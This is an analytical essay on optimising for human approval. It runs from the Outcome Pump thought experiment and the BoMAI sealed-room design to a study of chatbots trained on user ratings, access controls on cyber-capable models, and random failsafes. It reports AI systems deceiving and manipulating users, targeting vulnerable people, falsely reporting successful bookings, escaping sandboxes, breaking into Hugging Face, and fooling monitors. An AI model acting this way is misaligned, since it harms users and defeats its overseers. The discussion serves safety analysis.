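Armstrong proposes optimising less, by choosing at random among all acceptable worlds, meaning those that people would judge "pretty cool" or "really great". Suppose, for illustration, that one possible world in a million is good and acceptable, while one in a billion is a terrible marketing world that outscores all the good ones. A search through ten million worlds finds about ten good ones and has a 1% chance of including a marketing world. A search through a trillion finds about a million good worlds and a thousand marketing worlds, so the top scorer is almost certain to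 be a marketing world. But choosing at random among the acceptable worlds in the larger search would pick a marketing world only about one time in a thousand.

An Outcome Pump with an approval code already works in a similar way, since it doesn't look for the history that the user would approve most enthusiastically. But random choice is only as safe as the mixture of histories it draws from, and in the worse fire most of those histories are bad. Armstrong argues that siren and marketing worlds are rare because they must meet very specific criteria. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how rare they are.

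He also suggests searching only realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future would produce 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible worlds. He thinks so few are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions activates an AI that is itself optimising for the inspectors' approval.

One reader found the argument too abstract, because nobody can search through universes, and thought a hostile AI would be more likely to market itself. Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, then glance at the result and approve or reject it, and the siren problem would arise there too.

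### Sealing the operator in with the system

A system that can act in the world may influence the person who judges it. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky noted that a function for judging outcomes has to take some physical form, such as a human pressing a button. An AI that experimented to learn what controls the button would find that it could drug the human or build a robot to seize the button.

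Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a design in which the robot would be useless. Their system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a reinforcement learner, which chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. Its computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward is 0 for every remaining step.

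BoMAI plans only for the reward of the current episode. Its words can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then that reward is final. Gaining power outside or sending a gunman to the door would therefore not help it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the system, keeps the same room, door and operator.

Cohen and colleagues identify a gap in this reasoning. The reward is a number in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might come to model its reward as whatever number is stored there. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the evidence as well as the intended one does. BoMAI could then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory.

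The paper deals with this by adjusting BoMAI's initial beliefs. A world-model that may use ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that follows outside events during the episode should need extra cells. If β is small, that model starts with a much lower prior weight than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

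The safety theorem concerns "benign" world-models, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Under a separate theorem, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses some of its actions during training. This theorem also assumes that the mentor's way of choosing actions is among the possibilities BoMAI considers.

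As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among agents that scored above the median on OpenAI's public reinforcement learning leaderboard. They call this a proof of concept, and it is thin support for a claim about models of the whole world. The theorem also does not give the number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn very early that opening the door ends the reward, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. Nobody could run the algorithm as it stands, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

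These measures do not protect the operator's judgement. The operator is in the room because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, have no automatic score, and Cohen and colleagues say that this person is not a safety measure. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and correct ones only insofar as the operator can recognise them. It could also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside the room. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

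They think people can safely correct deception by trial and error. If a solution proves faulty, a better-informed team can return, hear a new proposal and ask BoMAI for the best argument against it. This makes sense as long as people eventually discover each deception.

*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen's forum post about the design, drew sharper objections. Wei Dai asked in the comments whether BoMAI would hack the operator's mind, if it could, to get the maximum reward. He also described a case in which the sealed room makes matters worse. Suppose the operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the truthful answer is yes, giving it would make the operator leave the room, which would end the reward, so BoMAI says no. Cohen conceded that BoMAI can only take on tasks that the operator can turn into a reward without leaving, such as giving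 an answer that sounds plausible, and that there is no guarantee about what happens to the operator.

Cohen suggested dividing the room in half and having a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis. The second operator could only end the episode. If the first operator came out hypnotised anyway, the designers could change the setup and try again. Dai replied that the more often they did this, the more likely they were to encounter a form of influence that did lasting harm, such as a bad but extremely persuasive set of ideas that the operator then spread. Cohen thought this unlikely because BoMAI gains nothing from what the operator does afterwards. He is right that the design doesn't select for harm outside the room, but it may well select for devotion to BoMAI, which could persist after the operator leaves.

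An earlier version of Cohen's idea relied less on approval. The operator would read BoMAI's answer, receive a randomly chosen prediction task, and commit to a prediction before leaving. Later events would determine the prediction's score, which would become BoMAI's reward, so an answer that misled the operator would tend to earn less. Cohen himself pointed out that if the tasks asked whether various compounds would block a protein, a simple scoring rule would reward the advice to say no every time, since most compounds don't work. He also noted that BoMAI might respond to a question about how to cure cancer by saying that the operator has more to learn about economics.

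### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Companies that run chatbots already collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what can happen when a model is trained to earn such approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models and received positive or negative ratings. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked, and repeated the process with the new model. The conversations started from 128,000 different openings in 28 scenarios, covering therapy, booking travel, advice about risky choices, and politics.

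The initial model behaved well, apart from some of its advice about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the therapy conversations, users said they strongly wanted to do something such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them. In its advice, it learned to leave out the negative consequences of a harmful choice if users who made that choice later gave better ratings. It also came to agree strongly with users' political views, whatever they were.

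In the booking scenario, as in the fire, the user couldn't see what had happened. The model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always returned an error. Users tended to give poor ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who believed the false claim and gave a thumbs up made an honest error, which a check on their mood would not have detected.

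The therapy results are relevant to the dispute about magically strong arguments because the model didn't need any. It learned to encourage what users already wanted to do, which is the kind of influence that the sceptic in the thread considered possible.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Such targeting is hard to find by random sampling. If the model misbehaved in every conversation with a vulnerable user and in no others, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. With 200 conversations, the chance would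 fall below 2%. An auditor who deliberately looked for vulnerable users would need to read far fewer.

These results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. The users were simulated, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones contained clearer clues than most people would give a chatbot. Williams and colleagues call the advice scenario unrealistic, but argue that the findings matter if even a small fraction of real users would reward harmful behaviour. Some probably would, although a model might find them harder to identify than the simulated users.

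They also tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's results on safety evaluations, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model as a judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation, since manipulation that the judge overlooks can still earn approval and stay in the training data. Adding a monitor to an Outcome Pump has the same effect.

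The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better. The researchers also gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad for their reasoning. Some of this reasoning was consistent with a strategy for manipulating the user, but the most noticeable pattern was reasoning that justified whatever training had rewarded. A monitor checking the scratchpad for an admission of bad intent would often find an argument that the advice was good for the user instead.

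## Identity checks and usage monitoring in deployed AI systems

Companies that sell access to powerful AI models put much of their effort into checking customers. Through access authentication, they decide who may open an account, what that account may ask for, and when to close it. They also monitor usage to find users who are themselves dangerous, but this monitoring would not detect a user being coerced at gunpoint.

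Most of the restrictions concern cybersecurity and biology, where the same skill can protect people or harm them. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both try to support protective uses while preventing harmful ones.

### One model, several levels of access

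Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two versions differ only in their safeguards. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Classifiers, which are automated filters that sort requests into categories, enforce the restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and most biology research. An older, less capable model answers these requests instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology.

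The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software that it runs with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes an announcement that Mythos 5 had become unavailable, and a later one that export controls had ended and a set of US organisations could use the model again with the government's approval.

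Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. On 6 October, Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program, a larger scheme with three tiers, and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

OpenAI took a similar approach with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes this rating as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get access within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

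The tiers now look like this, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the Daybreak help page from OpenAI.

| Company and tier | Who may have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no approval | Anyone | Routine work such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real |
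| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, standard | Anyone with access to the model | Threat modelling, reviewing code and fixing flaws |
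| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Companies and other organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to specialised cybersecurity models |

Even approved OpenAI customers have to switch Daybreak on before they get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, needs a separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

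Anthropic relaxes its safeguards mainly by adjusting the filters around a model. OpenAI found that this was not enough, because its models also learn in training to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models answered advanced cybersecurity requests, such as how to get past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with the usual filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the restriction on these requests was in the model rather than the filters, so OpenAI had to train another model to open access.

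### Proving who you are and what you do

To verify an individual, Anthropic asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team applicants must also prove their competence. An established firm can cite a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test beforehand.

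Passing these checks doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could divert an applicant's access to another use or compel the applicant to share it, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These questions go beyond authentication because the company has to predict what the applicant, and anyone with power over them, will do later.

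Both companies have revised their rules since launching the tiers. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. Its targets are now two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It also now accepts applications from companies that build defensive products on Claude, as long as their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. In August, OpenAI offered both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. It also applies tighter rules to GPT-6.2 Astra than to the original Astra. A Blue user whose organisation has Red approval can get fewer refusals on the original, but needs Red itself for the newer model.

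### From a flagged request to a ban

When someone asks Claude to write an exploit, Anthropic's safeguards first check the request against two categories. The first is uses that Anthropic prohibits for everyone, which in the Cyber Verification Program include extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The second is high-risk work with both defensive and offensive uses, which Anthropic blocks by default, though defenders can apply for an exception. Writing an exploit falls into the second category, so a Fable user would get a reply from the older model, while an approved Red Team user could go ahead.

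Anthropic also stores data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and it requires retention throughout the verification programme so that it can detect misuse. Stored data helps investigators because a request may look innocent until they see the ones that followed. Anthropic's default rules also require that a person be able to review anything automated monitoring flags. The company kept most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, out of the programme because Bedrock did not yet support such reviews.

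After a review, Anthropic may limit or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion. It may also ban the account, for instance after repeated violations, and the user can appeal the ban to its Safeguards team.

A hypothetical example shows why a person needs to review flagged accounts before the company bans them. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attempted attack, and the filter flags 95% of attacks and 1% of everything else. In a million sessions, it will flag 95 of the 100 attacks, along with 9,999 innocent sessions. If the company banned every flagged account, it would remove about 105 innocent users for each attacker. A reviewer can prevent most of these mistakes, but only by reading about 10,000 conversations, and a tired or hurried reviewer will make mistakes too.

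OpenAI controls Daybreak through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses, and legal attestations. It also encourages customers to turn on auto-review in Codex, its coding tool. If an agent (a model that carries out a task by using software) is about to do something that needs elevated permissions, auto-review evaluates the action first and can block it. Auto-review is closer to approving an outcome than to checking a customer, but because the approval is automated, it doesn't establish that the user wants the action.

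### How often the filters get in the way

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it estimated that the filters would switch users to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A rate of 4% would be one session in 25, and probably only a small fraction of those users were criminals. Anthropic acknowledged the false positives and promised to reduce them.

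Anthropic has since reported large reductions in how often its filters intervene. It expected Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool (iClarified, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 then had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 and about 40% fewer biology blocks. If both cybersecurity figures applied to the same users, 16% of the original blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4). The first figure was a forecast for Claude Code and the second a measurement across three products, so they can't be combined exactly, but both indicate fewer interventions.

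These figures don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. A filter can block less because it has become more accurate or because it lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that the gain came from accuracy, but the percentages alone can't establish that. A more informative figure comes from benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, on which Anthropic found that the filters for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 fired 85% less often than those at Fable 5's launch. Because the questions were harmless, the whole reduction was in mistaken blocks. Showing whether the change weakened security would require a similar figure for known malicious requests.

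OpenAI's completion rates come from an internal test of advanced, high-risk requests, so 1.5% is not the share of ordinary security questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answers. The 95.0% rate also doesn't mean that the answers worked.

### A stolen account

A thief who takes over a verified account gets the access its owner was approved for. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. The key, a small device, works only with the genuine website, so a thief who tricks the owner into typing a password on a fake page still cannot log in.

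Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace these keys at least every seven days. A weekly key stolen at a random moment remains valid for three and a half days on average. From 15 December, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys and requires a login method that resists fake websites. Red Team customers also need company accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

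These rules make theft much harder, but Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they follow some of them. If a theft succeeds, monitoring is the remaining protection, and it is least effective on the accounts that could be used to do the most damage. A request for a working exploit would stand out on the account of somebody who normally uses Claude to edit spreadsheets, but not on a Red Team account, where such requests are routine.

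### A verified user with bad intentions

Identity verification can't show whether an applicant will later decide to cause harm. An employee with a real passport, a clean background check and an approved account can still pass authentication after deciding to attack somebody. Verification probably deters some people, because the company knows whom to report, and it excludes applicants without a record of legitimate work.

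Monitoring is also difficult because what makes an attack wrong is often missing from the conversation. A request to test a particular bank's login page is legitimate if the bank has hired the user and a crime if it hasn't, but the text could be identical in both cases. OpenAI's rules reflect this by prohibiting work that lacks or exceeds authorisation, whatever the technique. But a model that receives a web address and a claim of permission can't check with the bank. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that they authorise each test in advance, but this is a commitment about their conduct, not proof of permission for a particular request.

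The tiers limit the damage. Individuals can get Defense Access after a short review, but it doesn't give them the tools for attacking a power grid. The caps of 75 and 25 users also mean fewer people to investigate if something goes wrong.

### A researcher whom the filters block

In April 2026, Claude Code refused to help a user look for interesting patterns in new options for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically as programmers manage their code. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes an error message that said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and linked to the verification programme. This is one person's experience, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

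Identity checks can considerably delay legitimate security research. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model finished work in less than a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, so it is unlikely to be typical. Still, a researcher who waits two weeks for approval may lose more than two weeks of progress, while criminals have no reason to wait for approval.

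An individual can apply for Defense Access and reapply a week after a refusal. But a freelance tester who develops exploits can't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for the tier that covers this work. Founding a company wouldn't help quickly, because Anthropic requires smaller firms to have been registered for a year and to have two qualified testers. Someone in a country that Anthropic considers risky could be fully qualified and still be refused access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted that the two companies now help to decide which defenders can compete, whereas talent, data and infrastructure once mattered most.

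A provider can sell a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model, so it doesn't have to choose between blocking them and trusting them. Large customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs. A hospital can then find flaws in its own software without having a model that will write exploits on request. The product doesn't serve researchers who need to try something new.

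### Models that anyone can download

These controls work only if the model runs on computers whose operator enforces them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, without an account, a filter or a monitor, and the developer can't recall the copy. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the downloaded copy will refuse them too, but the user can change that behaviour with further training. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how much additional training can change which requests a model refuses.

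Access control therefore delays misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, Anthropic predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models of the same class as Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast covers competitors in general, not only those that publish weights, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading defenders to hurry. But if the forecast is roughly right, withholding a capability from the public delays its misuse by about a year at most.

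A year's delay can have lasting value if defenders use it well, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever later obtains the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has worked with successive Claude models during 2026. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. He also said that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on measures of discovery, so each new model still finds flaws that the previous one missed. Defenders who receive the new model first get another head start, but those who are slow to install repairs, or whom the companies never approved, may benefit little.

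### What users give up

To detect misuse, a person or a program has to examine what users type. Anthropic's decision in June to keep 30 days of traffic upset customers who had paid for a service that stored nothing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described the backlash. If a company uses Claude to look for holes in its own systems, the stored conversations could serve as a guide to attacking it. Forrester's analysts also worried that safety monitoring and possible government access to the data were now closely related.

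Identity checks add another kind of sensitive data. TechRadar covered concerns that Anthropic would use the documents for other purposes. Anthropic denies this and says it doesn't train models on them. Its verification partner, Persona Identities, keeps the images, and Anthropic consults them there when necessary, such as during an appeal. Anthropic promises not to share them except in response to valid legal demands. That exception is normal, but it means the promise only partly addresses Forrester's worry. Users also have to trust Persona's security as well as Anthropic's.

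Anthropic's main response to concerns about stored conversations is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on prompts and responses kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises "complete privacy", equivalent to storing nothing. That seems too strong, since a program still reads the conversations on Anthropic's behalf, but the system does address the fear of a leak from Anthropic's own servers. It was not yet available when Mythos 5.2 came out in November. In the meantime, eligible customers who already had an exemption from storage could keep it, which protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic with less to investigate if one of them turns out to be an attacker.

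OpenAI likewise treats approval for Daybreak and exemption from storage as separate matters. Customers with such an exemption must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Neither company lets customers avoid monitoring simply by proving who they are, which seems reasonable because proof of identity shows little about a person's intentions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

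In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No identity check could have prevented this, because OpenAI was entitled to use its own models and no stolen account or dishonest customer was involved. Keeping the models from the public would not have helped either, because the harm came from the developer's own testing. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it released to Daybreak customers the following month, was not involved. As with the explosion in Yudkowsky's story, the rightful user controlled access and the system still did something that the user would have refused.

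The same could happen to a customer. An honest security tester with Red Team Access may give an agent permission to examine one server and find that it has moved on to another. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its users intend. It advises customers to run agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), specify which systems they may access, and monitor their actions, precautions that apply to the agent whoever is using it.

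Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement in five months, but 3.1% is still more than 50 tasks. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

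## Capping improbability with a random failsafe

A random failsafe limits how far an optimiser can push events to obtain an approval, which checks on the user do not. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed it along with the keypad. In a simple version, the Outcome Pump checks for the approval code at the deadline, and a random source makes a draw. With a small probability e, the pump accepts the run whatever has happened. Otherwise it accepts only if someone has entered the code. The draw must be independent of everything else, including the fire and the user. For example, the pump could accept the run if twenty fair coins all land heads, which would make e about one in a million.

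### Deriving the cap

Let a(o) again be the chance that the pump would accept an outcome o without the failsafe. With the failsafe, that chance becomes

e + (1 − e)a(o),

which is at least e and at most 1 for every outcome. The overall chance that a run ends in acceptance, A, is an average of these chances, so it is also at least e. The new probability of an outcome is its old probability times its own chance of acceptance, divided by A. Taking the largest possible chance of acceptance and the smallest possible A gives

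new probability ≤ old probability / e.

No outcome becomes more than 1/e times likelier than it would be with the pump off. Adding up the probabilities of individual outcomes extends this cap to any event, such as a gas explosion anywhere in the city. Unlike exceptions added to a wish, the cap covers events the designer did not think of beforehand.

This works because conditioning on acceptance makes every route to acceptance more likely, including twenty heads. If the other routes combined are much rarer than twenty heads, then in nearly every accepted run the coins landed heads and the rest of the evening went as usual.

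If e is one in a million, the cap is about 20 bits. A result that amounts to 10 bits of optimisation can become almost certain. A 20-bit result can have roughly an even chance, because it is about as unlikely as the coin outcome. A 30-bit result can have a chance of at most about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves that limit.

The cap doesn't make a bad wish safe. In the earlier example of a wish for the mother to be as far away as possible, the explosion had a natural probability of one in 10,000 and a final probability of 98.9%. A failsafe of one in a million reduces the final probability to about 50%, which is still terrible. A failsafe of one in a thousand reduces it to about 0.1%, but the mother is then still inside in 99% of accepted runs, so the pump achieves almost nothing. The explosion isn't improbable enough for a cap alone to rule it out and still allow the rescue.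 The approval code separates the two, and the failsafe limits what can happen when the code is hard to obtain honestly.

### The two fires with a failsafe

In the milder of the two earlier fires, a genuine rescue followed by approval had a probability of 10⁻³, and false approvals had a probability of 10⁻⁸. With e at 10⁻⁶, the rescue occurs in about 99.9% of accepted runs. The failsafe ends about one accepted run in 1,000, and about one in 100,000 ends in a false approval. The user therefore loses about one rescue in 1,000 in exchange for protection they hardly need.

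In the worse fire, the rescue has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The failsafe ends about 98.9% of accepted runs, false approvals account for about 1%, and rescues for about 0.1%. Without the failsafe, false approvals accounted for 91% and rescues for 9%.

The failsafe has cut the mother's chance of a genuine rescue from 9% to 0.1%, so the user may wonder whom it protects. If a false approval only means that a confused user types the code while their mother is still inside, it does little extra harm, since she would almost certainly have died anyway. A user who knew this might reasonably leave the failsafe out. The failsafe is much easier to justify if false approvals come with strokes, gunmen or damage to the neighbours, because the pump itself has made these harms more likely.

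The results for other values of e are as follows.

| Failsafe probability e | Milder fire: rescue | Milder fire: failsafe | Worse fire: rescue | Worse fire: false approval | Worse fire: failsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9% | 91% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | Over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | Over 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
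| 10⁻¹⁰ | Over 99.99% | 1 in 10 million | 9% | 90.1% | 0.9% |

A good value of e is well above the probability of a false approval and well below that of a genuine one. In the milder fire, these two probabilities are far enough apart to allow this easily. In the worse fire, no such value exists because a genuine approval is less likely than a false one. A high value of e makes the pump give up, while a low value still lets through ten false approvals for every genuine one.

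The designer needs a reasonable estimate of how often users approve a run by mistake, but doesn't need to know how likely a rescue is. If e is at least 100 times the probability of a false approval, false approvals can never make up more than 1% of accepted runs, whatever the user wishes for. A monitor that catches most errors would let the designer lower e and build a stronger pump that is equally safe by this standard.

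### Relying on the machine to break

Yudkowsky's original device already has a kind of limit, because a wish that is too unlikely ends in a spontaneous mechanical failure. If the pump breaks before it can reset time, that history remains. The derivation above then applies with the probability of a breakdown in place of e. A pump that breaks in one run in a million can make an outcome at most a million times more likely.

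But nobody chooses the pump's breakdown rate, and better manufacturing lowers it, which loosens the cap. A pump that breaks in one run in a billion can produce outcomes a thousand times more improbable than one that breaks in one run in a million. Conditioning on acceptance also favours the most common cause of breakdown, however destructive it is.

Suppose that a loose wire stops the pump with probability 10⁻⁶, a falling beam or a blast crushes it with probability 10⁻⁸, and the wished-for rescue happens with probability 10⁻⁹. Leaving false approvals aside, about 99% of accepted runs end with a loose wire, which hurts nobody. If the manufacturer improves the wiring so that it fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰, about 90% of accepted runs end with the pump being crushed, probably while the user is holding it. Adding a random failsafe that stops the pump with probability 10⁻⁶ would reduce that share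 to about 1%, because the pump would again have a harmless way to stop, without relying on poor wiring.

Hardware that resets by default protects the user from the beam, but it also removes the breakdown limit, because a loose wire can no longer end the resets. A designer who chooses this hardware therefore has more need of a random source.

One reader of the essay proposed a physical model of a pump that works without time travel. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality divides into branches that contain different results of each quantum event. Sensors and an AI judge whether the wish has come true. If it hasn't, the device sets off a bomb that triggers vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in that branch. People survive only in branches where the wish came true or the device malfunctioned. A dud bomb is the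 equivalent of the loose wire, and a random failsafe would deliberately leave the bomb unexploded in a small share of branches.

### Ten pumps guarding one another

One reader feared that ten pumps around the world, set to reset time whenever any one of them fails, would invite an astronomical threat. Some invented figures suggest that they could. If each pump has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an internal fault during the wish, all ten fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. An asteroid large enough to destroy all ten might have a probability of 10⁻¹² of arriving in the same period. If the user has wished for something with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and the pumps judge it by sensors alone, the asteroid is the final outcome about 99.9% of the time.

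With a single pump, the asteroid would have occurred in only about one accepted run in a million, because an internal fault is much more likely. The nine additional pumps made the system safer against every small failure, leaving only the large one, the asteroid. The pumps select whole histories, so they can select one in which the asteroid was on its way for years before anyone made the wish. Yudkowsky allows that aliens might happen to be close enough to carry out a rescue, and a reader pointed out that they could have been travelling for a thousand years to arrive at that moment.

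An approval code would make the asteroid less likely because a confused user might enter the code by mistake. The probability of that error is 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times the probability of the asteroid, so most hopeless wishes would end that way instead. The user's unreliability caps how improbable the outcome can be. If the designers require codes from two people whose errors are independent, the probability of a joint error falls to 10⁻¹⁶, and the asteroid becomes the likelier outcome again. Better authentication and monitoring can therefore make a failsafe more necessary.

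All ten pumps have to use the same random draw. If each had its own random source and any pump could still force a reset, a run would end only when all ten sources happened to accept it, which again has probability 10⁻⁶⁰. With one shared draw at one in a million, the asteroid's final probability is about one in a million, which is much lower than 99.9% but still a million times higher than if the user had left the pumps alone.

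### Asimov's chemical and the locked safe

Isaac Asimov's thiotimoline stories support the earlier commenter's warning about locking the chemical in a safe, but not the idea of pouring water on it to approve an outcome.

*The Endochronic Properties of Resublimated Thiotimoline* (Asimov, 1948) describes the chemical in the form of a research paper. Purified thiotimoline dissolves 1.12 seconds before anyone adds the water. Experimenters tried to withhold the water after the sample had dissolved, but they never succeeded, because the sample dissolved only if water was going to arrive. Even slight hesitation shortened the interval. The paper does not mention a safe or a flood. When someone is determined to withhold the water, the simplest consistent history is one in which the sample does not dissolve.

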